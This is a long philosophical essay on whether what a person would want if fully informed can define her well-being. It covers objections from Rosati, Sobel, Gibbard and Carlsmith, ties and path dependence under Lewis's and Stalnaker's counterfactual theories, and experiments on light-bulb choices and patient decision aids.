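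This matters for anyone who chooses by expected utility. Zimmerman (2020) gives the small-scale example of someone deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar yellow thing that looks like a grape. He could base his utility for eating it on what other people tell him, on watching them eat it, or on having eaten one himself. If he has never tried one and can't learn from testimony or observation how it will taste, he can't assign a utility to eating it.

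Paul is concerned with how a person can choose rationally, whereas a full-information account of well-being requires only that there be a truth about what she would want if she knew more. The woman can therefore be ignorant as long as her adviser isn't. But if the adviser can learn what parenthood is like only by raising a child, she will probably come to love the child and is unlikely to wish it had never existed. An adviser who has spent the same years without children may have grown fond of her freedom. We could let the adviser do both, but then Rosati's difficulty arises again, even for this one decision, because we would have to say which of these attachments she keeps when she compares the two lives.

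### Making do with less

Campbell proposes a way to compare lives that demands less of the adviser. He is interested in how well a life goes from the inside, and his adviser compares lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and inconsistencies. With 1,024 lives there are 523,776 pairs, but the adviser never has to keep more than two lives in mind. The ranking may not be perfectly precise, but Campbell thinks it can still be accurate enough, since we accept the same imprecision when we rank flavours of ice cream.

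Comparing lives in pairs reduces the strain on the adviser's memory, but it doesn't help with Rosati's argument, because the sympathetic and obtuse lives are already a pair. The appeal to approximation makes sense if a woman's good is independent of what anyone wants, since a rough judge can then come close to the right answer. On a full-information account, though, the right answer is whatever a perfectly informed adviser would want, and if no such adviser is possible, it is unclear what the rough judge is close to. A subjectivist could instead let the rough judge's wishes determine the woman's good, and accept that some similar lives are neither better nor worse than each other.

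The adviser might also know enough about a life without having lived it. Someone who has never had a kidney stone can be quite sure she doesn't want one. She doesn't know exactly what it feels like, but she knows it hurts more than the pains she has had, and she already wants to avoid pain. This reply to Sobel works well for familiar kinds of pain and pleasure, but less well for the monk, because falling in love might give him a new standard for judging lives instead of information about how a life scores on his present one.

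The most promising reply is to require less than full information. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account in which the adviser knows everything the person is capable of knowing. Brandt's therapy uses only facts that current science and public evidence support.

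Loeb objects that Brandt's limit makes a person's good depend too much on when she lives. In 1850, most doctors believed that bad air caused cholera. A Londoner who knew the best science of her day might have been happy to drink from a contaminated pump. Brandt's limit would then imply that the water was good for her, which is absurd. We can avoid this result by giving her the relevant truth whether or not anyone had discovered it. She could have understood that the water would make her ill, even though nobody could have told her so. A modest account should therefore limit how much a person has to take in, but not restrict her to what the experts of her time believed.

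### Whether the adviser's wishes have any pull

Even if the adviser does exist, Rosati argues that the adviser's wishes might lack authority, because a person's good must connect with what that person can care about as she is. As Shemmer explains the requirement, learning that you would want something under the ideal conditions should move you somewhat, even if the thing itself doesn't yet.

Norlin illustrates the objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them, and this adviser wants her to stop. But the actual woman lacks empathy, so she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't care that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie. Norlin says it is an empirical question whether people would care what their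 advisers wanted.

This objection is awkward for full-information theorists because they rely on the same requirement. Loeb notes the appeal of thinking that a person's good depends on something in her, since otherwise she might have no reason to care about it. An opponent could suppose that everyone also wants to pursue her own good, whatever it turns out to be. Loeb replies that this only moves the problem, because we can ask why anyone should have that desire. Rosati in effect asks the theorists to meet their own standard. Murphy (1999) compares the dispute to one about Rawls's theory of justice, in which critics ask why imaginary people's agreement on principles should bind real people.

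Rosati doesn't require the adviser to be the same person as the woman in the ordinary sense. She allows that the adviser's reactions may have authority if they answer the concerns that made the woman want a bird's-eye view. But she warns that learning so much would change a person in many ways, and that some of the new traits might be repugnant.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the adviser against Rosati. Rosati objects, among other things, that the account identifies a person with her present motives, and so can't deal with someone who wonders what kind of person to become. Beaulieu answers that people's ideals are among their motives, so an adviser can start from a harsh woman's desire to be gentler. This seems right, and it is a good reply for anyone who has such an ideal. Beaulieu also argues that the changes full information produces are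 beneficial, but that claim is harder for a full-information theorist to make. If a change benefits the woman only because her informed self would want it for her, we can't cite the benefit as a reason to trust her informed self.

### Knowledge that corrupts or disgusts

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes two cases where vivid knowledge seems to make someone's wishes worse. An honest official turns down bribes without much thought, but if he pictured in detail everything the money could buy, he might start to take them. Another man enjoys eating with his friends, but if he vividly imagined their digestive systems at work, he would be too disgusted to eat. Neither man has believed anything false or made a mistake in reasoning.

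Gibbard was criticising the use of full information to define rationality, and the cases bear somewhat differently on accounts of well-being. Perhaps the bribe would be good for the official, though wrong to take. The diner is a clearer counterexample, because dinner with his friends is surely good for him. A theory is mistaken if it implies that the dinner is bad for him because he could make himself feel sick by thinking about intestines.

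The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how we can tell such corruption from insight. In his essay *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. To an altruist who learns that it would convert him too, the book looks like brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a more compelling way to live. Carlsmith also describes machines that produce intense bliss, whose users come to regard time in the machine as the highest good. These users may have become addicts or discovered how good such experiences are.

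We might try to rule out any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could persuade people of anything. Carlsmith sees two problems with this test. People come to love their home towns in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but we don't usually regard this as brainwashing. The novel also passes the test, because it converts people through its content.

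Two of Shemmer's examples make the same difficulty more vivid. In one, a man despises gay people. His adviser is stranded on an island with a gay man for two weeks, comes to respect him, and wants the actual man to change his attitudes completely. In the other, a gay man's adviser has his first relationship with a woman and comes to feel disgust at his former life. Most readers will reasonably say that the first adviser has learned something and the second has gone wrong. But an experience changed what each adviser wanted, and subjectivists can't distinguish them by saying that only the first now wants what is worth wanting. They would have to show that the second adviser's disgust distorts his picture of his former life, or that it conflicts with something else he cares about.

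### An adviser who looks down on me

An adviser who isn't corrupt may still know and have experienced too much to be a good judge of the life of the person he advises. Sobel suggests that someone with vastly more knowledge and experience might regard his actual self much as we would regard a future in which we had suffered serious brain damage. He might even think he would be better off dead than living like that. It would be strange to conclude that death is best for an ordinary, contented person because a superhuman version of him would find his life unbearable.

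Some of this reaction may be the pain of losing something, which would be less of a problem for the theory. Suppose the adviser rates his own life at 100, the monk's two best options at 20 and 12, and death at 0. Moving to these outcomes would mean losses of 80, 88 and 100. If losses feel twice as bad to him as they are, the figures become 160, 176 and 200, but the order is the same and death is still the worst. So the pain of loss alone wouldn't make him wish his actual self dead. For that, he would have to find the ordinary life degrading and rate it below 0. Sobel worries that he might, and nothing in the idea of being fully informed rules this out.

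Carlsmith imagines an adviser who is friendlier but just as remote. He thinks a fully informed being would need a memory and an intelligence far beyond any human's, so he pictures a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something for which humans have no concept. When Carlsmith asks about its appeal, galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

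Carlsmith imagines that he can create either the world galaxy Joe favours or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he doesn't know whether that process would let him see something precious or give him alien aims. On a full-information account he ought to defer, because galaxy Joe meets all its requirements. Yet if he chose the puppies, few people would think he had misunderstood his own good.

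### Starting from my own motives

Railton has a reply to several of these objections. His adviser starts out as the actual person, with that person's motives, and considers what he would want to want if he were back in that person's position. The adviser is therefore not a stranger, and the actual person does not have to share the adviser's tastes.

The reply works for Gibbard's diner. The adviser may be unable to stop thinking about intestines, but he knows the actual man doesn't think about them, so he can want the man to go to dinner. The reply also helps with the woman who criticises her friends, provided she wants to keep them. Her adviser can point out that they are starting to avoid her. Although the adviser needed empathy to notice this, it should matter to her because it concerns something she already wants.

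Railton's reply is less help with the official. Once the adviser has acquired a strong taste for money, he will probably still have it when he considers what he would want in the official's position. He began with the official's motives but no longer has them. The same is true of galaxy Joe, who started out as Carlsmith. Railton's reply may also make Sobel's problem worse, because it requires a superhuman adviser to imagine becoming an ordinary man again, which is what horrifies him.

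Shemmer tries to tie the adviser more closely to the actual person, starting from a difficulty in Railton's formula. A man is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass holds bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His adviser supposedly wants him to want to leave it alone. But if nobody tells the man anything, this desire would have to appear for no reason he could see, and it would be odd to wish such a sudden break on anyone. We could have the adviser assume that the man knows everything the adviser knows, but then the man would have become his own adviser, and Railton's reason for separating them would disappear.

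Shemmer's solution is that the adviser may want the man to have a desire only if it would be rational for the man to adopt it on learning that the adviser wants him to. This is why Shemmer requires that advice be justifiable to the man or to someone the man reasonably trusts. Advice about a glass of petrol meets this requirement easily, because someone could show the man evidence of what is in the glass, and he doesn't want to die. Galaxy Joe's advice fails unless there is someone Carlsmith could reasonably trust who understands the mirrors.

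The requirement also excludes advice about much more ordinary choices. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the tasting caused the adviser's preference but didn't justify it. Unless vanilla serves some aim the man already has or ought to have, the adviser can't give him a reason to want it. Shemmer's other example is a man in the mood for an action film who goes to see the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but it makes him long for something subtler, and he has a terrible time. We would naturally say that a drama would have been better for him. On Shemmer's reading of Railton's account, it wouldn't have been, because nothing the man could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his mind. Shemmer concludes that we must either reject the account or revise our ordinary ideas about well-being.

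The obvious answer is that the man wants an enjoyable evening, and his adviser knows that he would enjoy the drama. Shemmer objects, as he did about the expensive wine, that this relies on the idea of pleasure. But a subjectivist could explain well-being by informed wishes and pleasure in some other way. Shemmer also argues that nobody could check whether the adviser's delight feels the same as the man's. That standard seems too strict. If the adviser has correctly predicted the man's reactions to the last twenty films, the man has good public evidence about the next one. Such a record is easy to build for films and ice cream, but harder for religious conversion or parenthood, which most people go through only a few times, if at all.

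### What a more modest adviser avoids

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments concern only accounts on which a person knows everything about her options. Murphy, who thinks that subjectivists shouldn't idealise at all, likewise allows that a more modest requirement might escape her criticisms and Sobel's. A modest requirement clearly does escape many of the objections. Finding out what is in a glass doesn't take 82,000 years or drive anyone mad. A woman who has just learned that her glass holds petrol won't look down on her earlier self for being about to drink it, and her earlier self will understand the new wish to leave it alone as soon as someone explains it. Sobel's complaint, which Murphy quotes, is that the limitations that full-information accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", but a modest account leaves most of those limitations in place.

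Other objections apply even when the person gains very little information. The problem arises for Gibbard's diner after one vivid thought about digestion, and for Carlsmith's altruist after one book. Shemmer's argument, if it works, applies to a single spoonful of vanilla. Paul's examples involve one decision each, and Rosati's argument that some lives exclude each other requires only two lives, as long as they call for different kinds of people. Limiting the information makes these problems less frequent, but anyone who uses a modest account still has to say which changes in preference count as learning.

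Modesty also has a drawback. Carlsmith notes that full information has a special attraction for people who don't believe in independent facts about value. A fully informed person has no facts left to learn, so she needn't put off deciding until she knows more. The next fact might change a partly informed person's mind, so a theorist who stops short of full information has to explain why she stopped there.

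For the monk, a modest improvement might be a summer working in a garden outside the monastery. He would still be recognisably himself and could tell the abbot afterwards what he wanted and why. Suppose he comes back wanting to leave the monastery. The gardener may say the summer opened his eyes, while the abbot may say it led him astray. If they agree about what he saw and did, more facts about gardening are unlikely to settle their disagreement.

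## Do the facts settle what I would want?

If the monk had spent his summer in a restaurant kitchen instead of a garden, he might have come back wanting to be a cook. If he had spent time in both, he might have preferred whichever he tried first. This is a problem for full-information accounts, because there may be no single thing he would want if he were fully informed.

"If he were fully informed, he would want the garden" is a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen if something were the case. The two best-known philosophical theories of what makes counterfactuals true disagree about cases where either outcome could happen.

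### What makes a "would" true

Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories of counterfactuals both use *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. To find out whether a glass would break if someone dropped it, we consider the closest worlds in which someone drops it, meaning those that otherwise differ as little as possible from ours. We ignore more distant worlds, such as those where magic has made the glass unbreakable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, the counterfactual is true if the glass breaks in all the closest worlds. So "the monk would want the garden if he were informed" is true if and only if he wants it in all the closest worlds where he is informed.

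"Closest" can't simply mean "most alike overall". Kit Fine pointed out that if President Nixon had pressed the button to launch nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours, which has had no nuclear war. By the same reasoning, the world most like ours in which the monk is informed might be one where he learns all about gardening and, by some fluke, still wants exactly what he wants now. Lewis replied by ranking what matters to closeness. We should first avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then keep as much of history as possible exactly as it was, and then avoid small violations. Rough similarity in what happens afterwards counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, we change the monk's information and let his mind take its usual course, which is what full-information theorists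 want.

Stalnaker holds that there is never more than one closest world, while Lewis allows several to be equally close. Their standard example concerns the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* describes these two worlds as seeming equally close to ours. Hannikainen quotes Lewis as denying both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

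Now suppose that some of the closest informed monks want the garden and the rest want the kitchen. The two theories give these results:

| Statement | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| If informed, he would want the garden | False | Unsettled |
| If informed, he would want the kitchen | False | Unsettled |
| Either he would want the garden if informed, or he would want the kitchen if informed | False | True |
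| If informed, he would want one or the other | True | True |

A full-information theorist who follows Lewis must say that neither the garden nor the kitchen is good for the monk, even though every informed version of him wants one of them. Stalnaker treats ties as a kind of vagueness. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity*, a man of 32 wonders whether he would be 35 if he were older. Stalnaker compares this to asking whether a patch of colour on the border of red is red. We can settle the vagueness by picking one of the tied worlds, and a statement is true only if it is true whichever we pick. Neither "he would want the garden" nor "he would want the kitchen" passes this test, but "he would want the garden or he would want the kitchen" does.

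Some of our judgements about probability favour Stalnaker. If nobody ever tosses a fair coin, it seems 50% likely that it would have landed heads if someone had. But on Lewis's theory, if the heads world and the tails world tie, it is false that the coin would have landed heads, so we should give this no credence. Mandelkern, in *Talking about worlds*, uses judgements about credence to defend *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either a thing would happen or it would not. It also seems natural to say that the monk would probably want the garden, if most ways of informing him led him to want it.

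We could try to break the tie, because which worlds count as close depends partly on what we are talking about. The philosopher W. V. Quine noticed that we might say Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge in the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. The bomb sounds right if we are discussing his brutality, and the catapults if we are discussing his choice of weapons. Similarly, if the monk's window overlooks the garden, we might count the worlds where he learns about gardening first as closest. But then moving him to a room above the kitchen could change what is good for him, which is hard to believe.

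Yudkowsky's phrase "if we knew more" also leaves open how much more we would know. Lewis asks us to suppose that a line one inch long were longer than an inch. For any extra length we imagine, a smaller one would be closer to the actual length, so no possible world where the line is longer is the closest to ours. Similarly, the smallest change that would make the monk know more may be that he learns the price of a spade. Stalnaker replies that tiny differences usually don't matter, and that when they do, we shouldn't use such imprecise words. So anyone who appeals to what a person would want if she knew more should specify how much more.

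### Three facts in six orders

An example shows how ties can arise even when every version of a person has the same information. Suppose the monk is going to learn three facts:

- **Friends.** Cooks work side by side and often become close friends.
- **Silence.** A gardener works in silence for most of the day.
- **Trees.** A gardener can plant a tree and watch it grow for thirty years.

The monk has never thought much about any of this. The first fact he hears makes him care about something new, and that concern shapes how he sees the other facts. If he hears about the friends first, he starts to long for company, and the silence and the trees appeal to him less than they otherwise would. We can represent this by giving 3 points to the fact he hears first and 1 point to each of the others.

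| Order | Kitchen | Garden | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, silence, trees | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| Friends, trees, silence | 3 | 2 | Kitchen |
| Silence, friends, trees | 1 | 4 | Garden |
| Silence, trees, friends | 1 | 4 | Garden |
| Trees, friends, silence | 1 | 4 | Garden |
| Trees, silence, friends | 1 | 4 | Garden |

He always ends up knowing all three facts, but four of the orders leave him wanting the garden and two leave him wanting the kitchen. This is *path dependence*, in which the result of learning or reflection depends on the route taken. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith observes that much of real life is path-dependent. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical job in Delaware, so you move there with her, read Seneca and acquire new friends and opinions. He suggests that idealised learning may be path-dependent too.

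For a subjectivist, how much friendship ought to matter to the monk depends on what he cares about, and the order in which he learns the facts changes that. So she can't just say that he gives too much weight to the first fact, even though an ideal reasoner's credences don't depend on the order of the evidence. She could insist on equal weights, which would give the garden 2 points and the kitchen 1, but she would then have to explain why three facts that appeal to such different concerns should count equally for him.

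The result can also depend on how someone presents the facts. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which Velleman (1988) discusses in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, relies on vivid representations of the facts, but a fact can have more than one vivid representation. "Nobody will interrupt him for six hours" and "nobody will speak to him for six hours" describe the same working day. We could show the monk a film of a gardener absorbed in his pruning, or one of the same gardener eating lunch alone in a shed.

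If he sees the lonely lunch, the silence will count in favour of the kitchen, so two facts will favour the kitchen and only the trees will favour the garden. He will then want the garden only if he hears about the trees first, because that gives the garden 3 points and the kitchen 2. Four of the six orders now lead to his wanting the kitchen, though the facts are the same as before. We could show him both films, but we would still have to choose which to show first.

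Even if we fixed the order and the presentation, we would still have to choose a procedure for thinking the facts over. Suppose the monk reflects until the advantage of the first fact has worn off, and the silence appeals to him again. If he then gives equal attention to each *fact*, the garden wins by 2 points to 1. If he gives equal attention to each *career*, the one fact about the kitchen gets as much attention as the two facts about the garden combined, and the result is a tie. Both procedures seem fair, and we couldn't decide which to use by learning more facts about kitchens or gardens.

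### Who picks the procedure?

Carlsmith asks what could justify using one procedure rather than another. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal, "maximise paperclips", is written in one part of its program. We could give the robot more information without changing that part. But we wouldn't need to idealise the robot to find out what it values, because we could read the program. A person's beliefs, desires and habits of thought are too tangled for this. Idealisation is supposed to turn the tangle into a consistent set of values, so we can't choose a procedure by checking whether it preserves those values.

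We could try to choose an idealisation procedure without relying on the person's attitudes at all. Carlsmith thinks that giving people full information is the most attractive procedure of this kind, but he doubts that it would produce a single answer, because of path dependence. It may also leave a person's inner conflicts unresolved. If, as Hume thought, we can't work out what to want for its own sake from what we know now, then we couldn't work it out from knowing everything either. We would have to add further instructions, such as that the person should be calm or empathetic, and these seem to bring in value judgements. For example, we would need a reason to trust what people want when they are calm more than what they want when they are agitated.

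Philosophers often try to settle such conflicts by seeking *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers using whatever standards work in subjects like physics, where we can check the answers. If simple theories are often true there, perhaps we should prefer simple values too. But he asks why a standard that helps us find the truth should apply to values, since subjectivists think there is no independent truth about them to find.

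One could instead use the procedure that the person himself favours, as Yudkowsky partly does when he asks what someone would want if he were more the person he wishes to be. Carlsmith objects that people can be as conflicted about procedures as they are about careers. Telling such a person to use the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to settle the matter by voting under the best system. Carlsmith adds that a person's preference among procedures might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast, and that it isn't obvious why his wishes about procedures should have authority over his other wishes. If a woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this, we need a reason to let the second desire overrule the first.

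Carlsmith also objects that this approach makes the person infallible about procedures. Suppose the monk favours a procedure for reflecting and then learns that it would make him stop caring about his mother. He might reasonably take this as a sign that the procedure is flawed. Some people would even choose procedures that kept them ignorant for ever. If we reply that they wouldn't choose these with better information, we are no longer relying on the attitudes they actually have.

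That leaves the procedure that the person *would* favour if he were idealised. This is circular, since we would have to know how to idealise him before we could find out what he would favour. We could break the circle by accepting any procedure that the person approves of after going through it, but as Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap." Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips might well be grateful for it. A monk who becomes a cook may also be glad that he heard about the friends first, and one who becomes a gardener may be glad that he didn't, so the test can't help us choose between the two orders.

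If we mix actual and idealised approval, it is unclear where to stop idealising. Suppose we say that something is valuable for you if ten copies of you would want it after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

One commenter on the essay suggests taking very small steps, each of which the person approves before the next. Carlsmith thinks this is a reasonable way to find advisers who are better than we are now. It would rule out the brainwashing if the person would refuse the first step. But hearing about the cooks' friendships is a very small step, and the monk would have no reason to refuse it, so small steps don't remove path dependence. These objections count mostly against the claim that one procedure is uniquely correct, and much less against the aim of a friend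 who only wants to help the monk think more clearly than he does now.

### Whether rational people would agree

None of this would matter if every reasonable procedure gave the same result. Michael Smith hopes for something stronger, that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) argues that Smith doesn't adequately justify either of two claims. The first is that there can be truths about what people have reason to do only if fully rational creatures would converge in what they want. The second is that we can be fairly confident that they would.

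A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by comparing desires with beliefs about matters we can work out without observation, such as mathematics. Perhaps what is true in such matters is what we would all believe if our beliefs were as informed, coherent and unified as possible. If we replace "belief" with "desire" and "true" with "valuable", we get something close to Smith's theory. According to the post, we have as much reason to expect agreement in these desires as in these beliefs.

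The comparison with mathematics supports convergence less than it seems to. Mathematicians agree largely because they can check one another's proofs, and it is hard to see what could serve as a proof in an argument between the monk who wants the garden and the monk who wants the kitchen, when both have coherent desires. Philosophers also reason without much observation, and they often fail to converge. Lewis and Stalnaker, for example, knew each other's arguments about counterfactuals well and still disagreed. Smith could reply that neither was fully rational or fully informed, but even then their example wouldn't give us much confidence in convergence.

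We probably don't need everyone to agree, either. Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that our moral commitments need not presuppose that rational agents must converge on them. The case is even stronger for well-being, since nobody expects the same career to be good for everyone. A full-information account needs only the various informed versions of one person to agree. These versions share a body and a past, so they are more likely to agree than strangers are, but the six versions of the monk share these too and still disagree.

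Even agreement among idealised selves might not be enough. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, and yet is in some sense wrong. He also describes a friend who was distressed to think that the friend's own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, even if every route to full information leads to it. This is reassuring, but someone who takes this advice can't also hold that his idealised self's wishes determine what is good for him.

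### Living with several answers

Suppose the versions of the monk do disagree. A cautious theorist could count only what they all agree on. If all six want to leave the monastery, then leaving is good for him, but the facts don't settle where he should go next. Carlsmith similarly argues that his possible idealised selves may differ about a great deal, but probably not many of them want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. However, if we require unanimity, a single eccentric can block any conclusion. If we add a seventh monk, who happened to read a moving life of a hermit before he learned the other facts and now wants to stay, there is nothing they all agree on. It seems better to require a large majority, although there is no obvious threshold.

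We could call the options that remain *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. Suppose a kitchen offers slightly better pay, worth half a point to every version of the monk. If the two careers had been equally good, the extra pay would make the kitchen better. But the four versions who want the garden still prefer it, by 4 points to 1½, so the careers weren't equally good.

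Incomparability can leave the monk worse off if he forgets what he has given up. Suppose he swaps a place in a good garden for one in a kitchen, then swaps that for a garden with slightly lower pay than the first. Neither swap was for something worse, but all six versions would rather he had kept the first garden. He can avoid this by treating his decision to give up the first garden as a reason not to accept a worse one later.

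Another approach is to let the versions vote, in what Carlsmith and others call a *moral parliament*. If the six monks who saw the film of the absorbed gardener get one vote each, the garden wins by four to two. If we add the six who saw the lonely lunch, who vote four to two for the kitchen, the careers tie at six votes each. Adding up the points of all twelve also gives a tie, at 30 each. So the result depends on which versions we include, and we would have to choose a voting rule as well.

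Parliaments can also make deals, which may be more useful than voting. The versions who want the kitchen mainly want company, and most who want the garden mainly want quiet or trees. They might all settle for a large garden with a team of six, where the monk would have company at lunch and quiet in the afternoon. None of them started out wanting this, but it gives nearly all of them something they care about. The parliament therefore seems promising as a way of finding good compromises, but less plausible as an account of what *makes* something good for the monk. If he hears that imaginary versions of himself have voted four to two for the garden, some for the silence and others for the trees, he may reasonably ask what that has to do with him.

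We could let the actual monk decide. He would meet his six informed selves, or at least hear each of them describe the life he recommends, and choose which of them to trust. This keeps his good close to his own motives. Each candidate already has the facts, so the monk is choosing between sets of wishes that have all passed the test, and he can't end up with the equivalent of a glass of petrol. We can therefore rely on him here, though this may seem odd when we idealised him because he knew so little. People do something similar when they turn down a job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

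However, the monk's choice may depend on the order in which he meets the candidates, and six candidates can come in 720 orders. He may also be unable to understand some of them, if they have become as strange as the galaxy-brained adviser Carlsmith imagines. Carlsmith still reaches a view of this kind. He regards his possible selves as a crowd of advisers, and thinks it is up to him how far to listen to any of them. On his view, a person who makes such a choice is partly creating their values rather than discovering them. This may well be right, but it is a considerable retreat for a full-information theorist, who hoped that what the monk *would* want had already fixed what was good for him.

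The simplest response is to accept that "good for him" is vague. Nobody knows exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but heaps exist, and we would be suspicious of a theory that gave a definite verdict on every pile. We might expect a theory of well-being to leave some questions open too. But it rarely matters whether a borderline pile is a heap, whereas the monk may have to live for forty years with the answer to a borderline question about his career.

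### When the lack of an answer matters

A split between the garden and the kitchen needn't be serious for the monk. If every version of him would be reasonably content in either place, he can pick either. The first table gives him some reason to lean towards the garden. The four versions who want the garden prefer it by 3 points, while the two who want the kitchen prefer it by only 1, so choosing the garden risks less disappointment. This assumes that we can compare the strength of their wishes, and the monks who saw the other film would lean the other way. But if he can change jobs later, he loses little by trying one.

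The split is a much more serious problem when a choice is permanent and some versions would find the result terrible. Suppose the monk must decide tomorrow whether to take vows that bind him for life. Half of his informed versions think that leaving would betray everything he loves, and the other half think that staying would waste his life. They agree on nothing that would help him decide, and he can't compromise between taking the vows and refusing them. His later approval wouldn't show that he chose well, because either choice may turn him into someone who is glad he made it. He should probably postpone the vows if he can. Otherwise, he will have to decide without an idealised preference to guide him.

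The abbot is in a different position, because he is deciding for someone else. A full-information account seemed to give him a reason to overrule the monk, because a better-informed monk would want something different. But he has that reason only when the better-informed versions of the monk largely agree. They would all want him to take away a glass of petrol, so he can do that without hesitation. If some would want the garden and others the kitchen, he can't claim to know better than the monk which is good for him, and he may as well let the monk choose.

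## Do real people's preferences settle when they learn and reflect more?

Researchers have given people a little more information, or a second chance to think, and recorded what happened to their choices. Nobody in these studies came close to full information, but the results still matter because idealised preferences would be much easier to rely on if small improvements in information or reflection tended to make people's preferences more stable.

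An experiment *adds information* when researchers tell people facts about their options that they may not have known. It *adds reflection* when researchers get people to look again at their choices without telling them anything new about the options. The two overlap slightly, because someone who finds that two of her choices conflict has learned a fact about herself, much as the house buyer did when he added up his own figures.

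For each study, we can ask whether people came to agree with one another or only became more consistent individually, and whether their new preferences lasted. We can also ask whether a different order or wording would have changed the result, and whether the participants approved of how their preferences had changed.

### The cost of a light bulb

In 2010, most American light sockets still held incandescent bulbs, although compact fluorescent bulbs used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. People may have disliked fluorescent light, or they may not have realised how much they could save. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tried to find out which by telling people about the savings.

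The researchers recruited 1,533 people from a nationally representative online panel and gave each of them $10 to spend. Most participants chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at fifteen combinations of prices. Some then read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, and answered a question that checked their understanding. A control group read about other things, such as trends in bulb sales. Everyone then chose at all fifteen combinations, and the researchers carried out one choice at random, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

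When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the extra amount people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by $2.30 on average. But people's responses varied widely, and nearly a quarter of the informed group still preferred incandescents at equal prices.

How the information was presented seems to have made little difference. Participants who also read about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up, changed their choices by about as much as those who read only about the benefits. Participants who made no choices before reading the information ended up with much the same preferences as those who had.

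It is less clear how much of the information participants absorbed. In a survey at the end, only about 30% of the informed group gave roughly the right figure for the savings. Making the fluorescent bulb a dollar cheaper also led about another 10% of the group to choose it, which is odd if they had all understood that it would save them $40. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that some people expected to break the bulb or throw it away early, or gave too little weight to savings that arrive a few cents at a time. Heathwood's version of full information requires people to appreciate the facts vividly, and these participants had only read one fact and answered a question about it.

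The information had no clear effect in a second experiment, with 1,087 shoppers in four large home improvement stores. Research assistants used an iPad to show half of them what each type of bulb would cost to run, given how much they expected to use it. This raised the share of fluorescent purchases by 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas an extra 20% discount raised it by about 10 points. The shoppers may already have learned about running costs from the store's displays, or lost track of the figures among hundreds of packages.

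Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted or whether people approved of it. Allcott and Taubinsky nevertheless use the informed choices from the online experiment to measure what is good for buyers. In their main calculation, banning incandescents makes buyers worse off by 44 cents a package on average, because people who still want them after being informed lose more than the uninformed gain. This assumes that the information was a "pure nudge", which removed ignorance and inattention and had no other effect. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and the ban is beneficial under some of the alternatives they consider.

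### Patients and voters

Doctors have tested the effects of information on a much larger scale with *patient decision aids*. These are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for treatment or screening, with their likely benefits and harms, and prompt patients to reflect on which of these matter most to them. They are meant for patients who can still choose, unlike those whose wishes somebody else has to predict.

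In the Cochrane review *Decision Aids for People Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions*, Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used them were also about 75% more likely to make a choice that matched their own informed values, and they showed no sign of regretting their decisions more.

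A patient who dreads surgery and one who dreads living with pain can read the same leaflet and rightly choose different treatments. So the match between choices and values is a better test of an aid than whether everyone picks the same option. But an aid could also improve the match by changing the values that patients report. Suppose a leaflet describes an operation's scar at length. A woman who had never worried about scars may start to, say so on the questionnaire, and turn down the operation. Her choice now matches her values, but the leaflet has influenced both.

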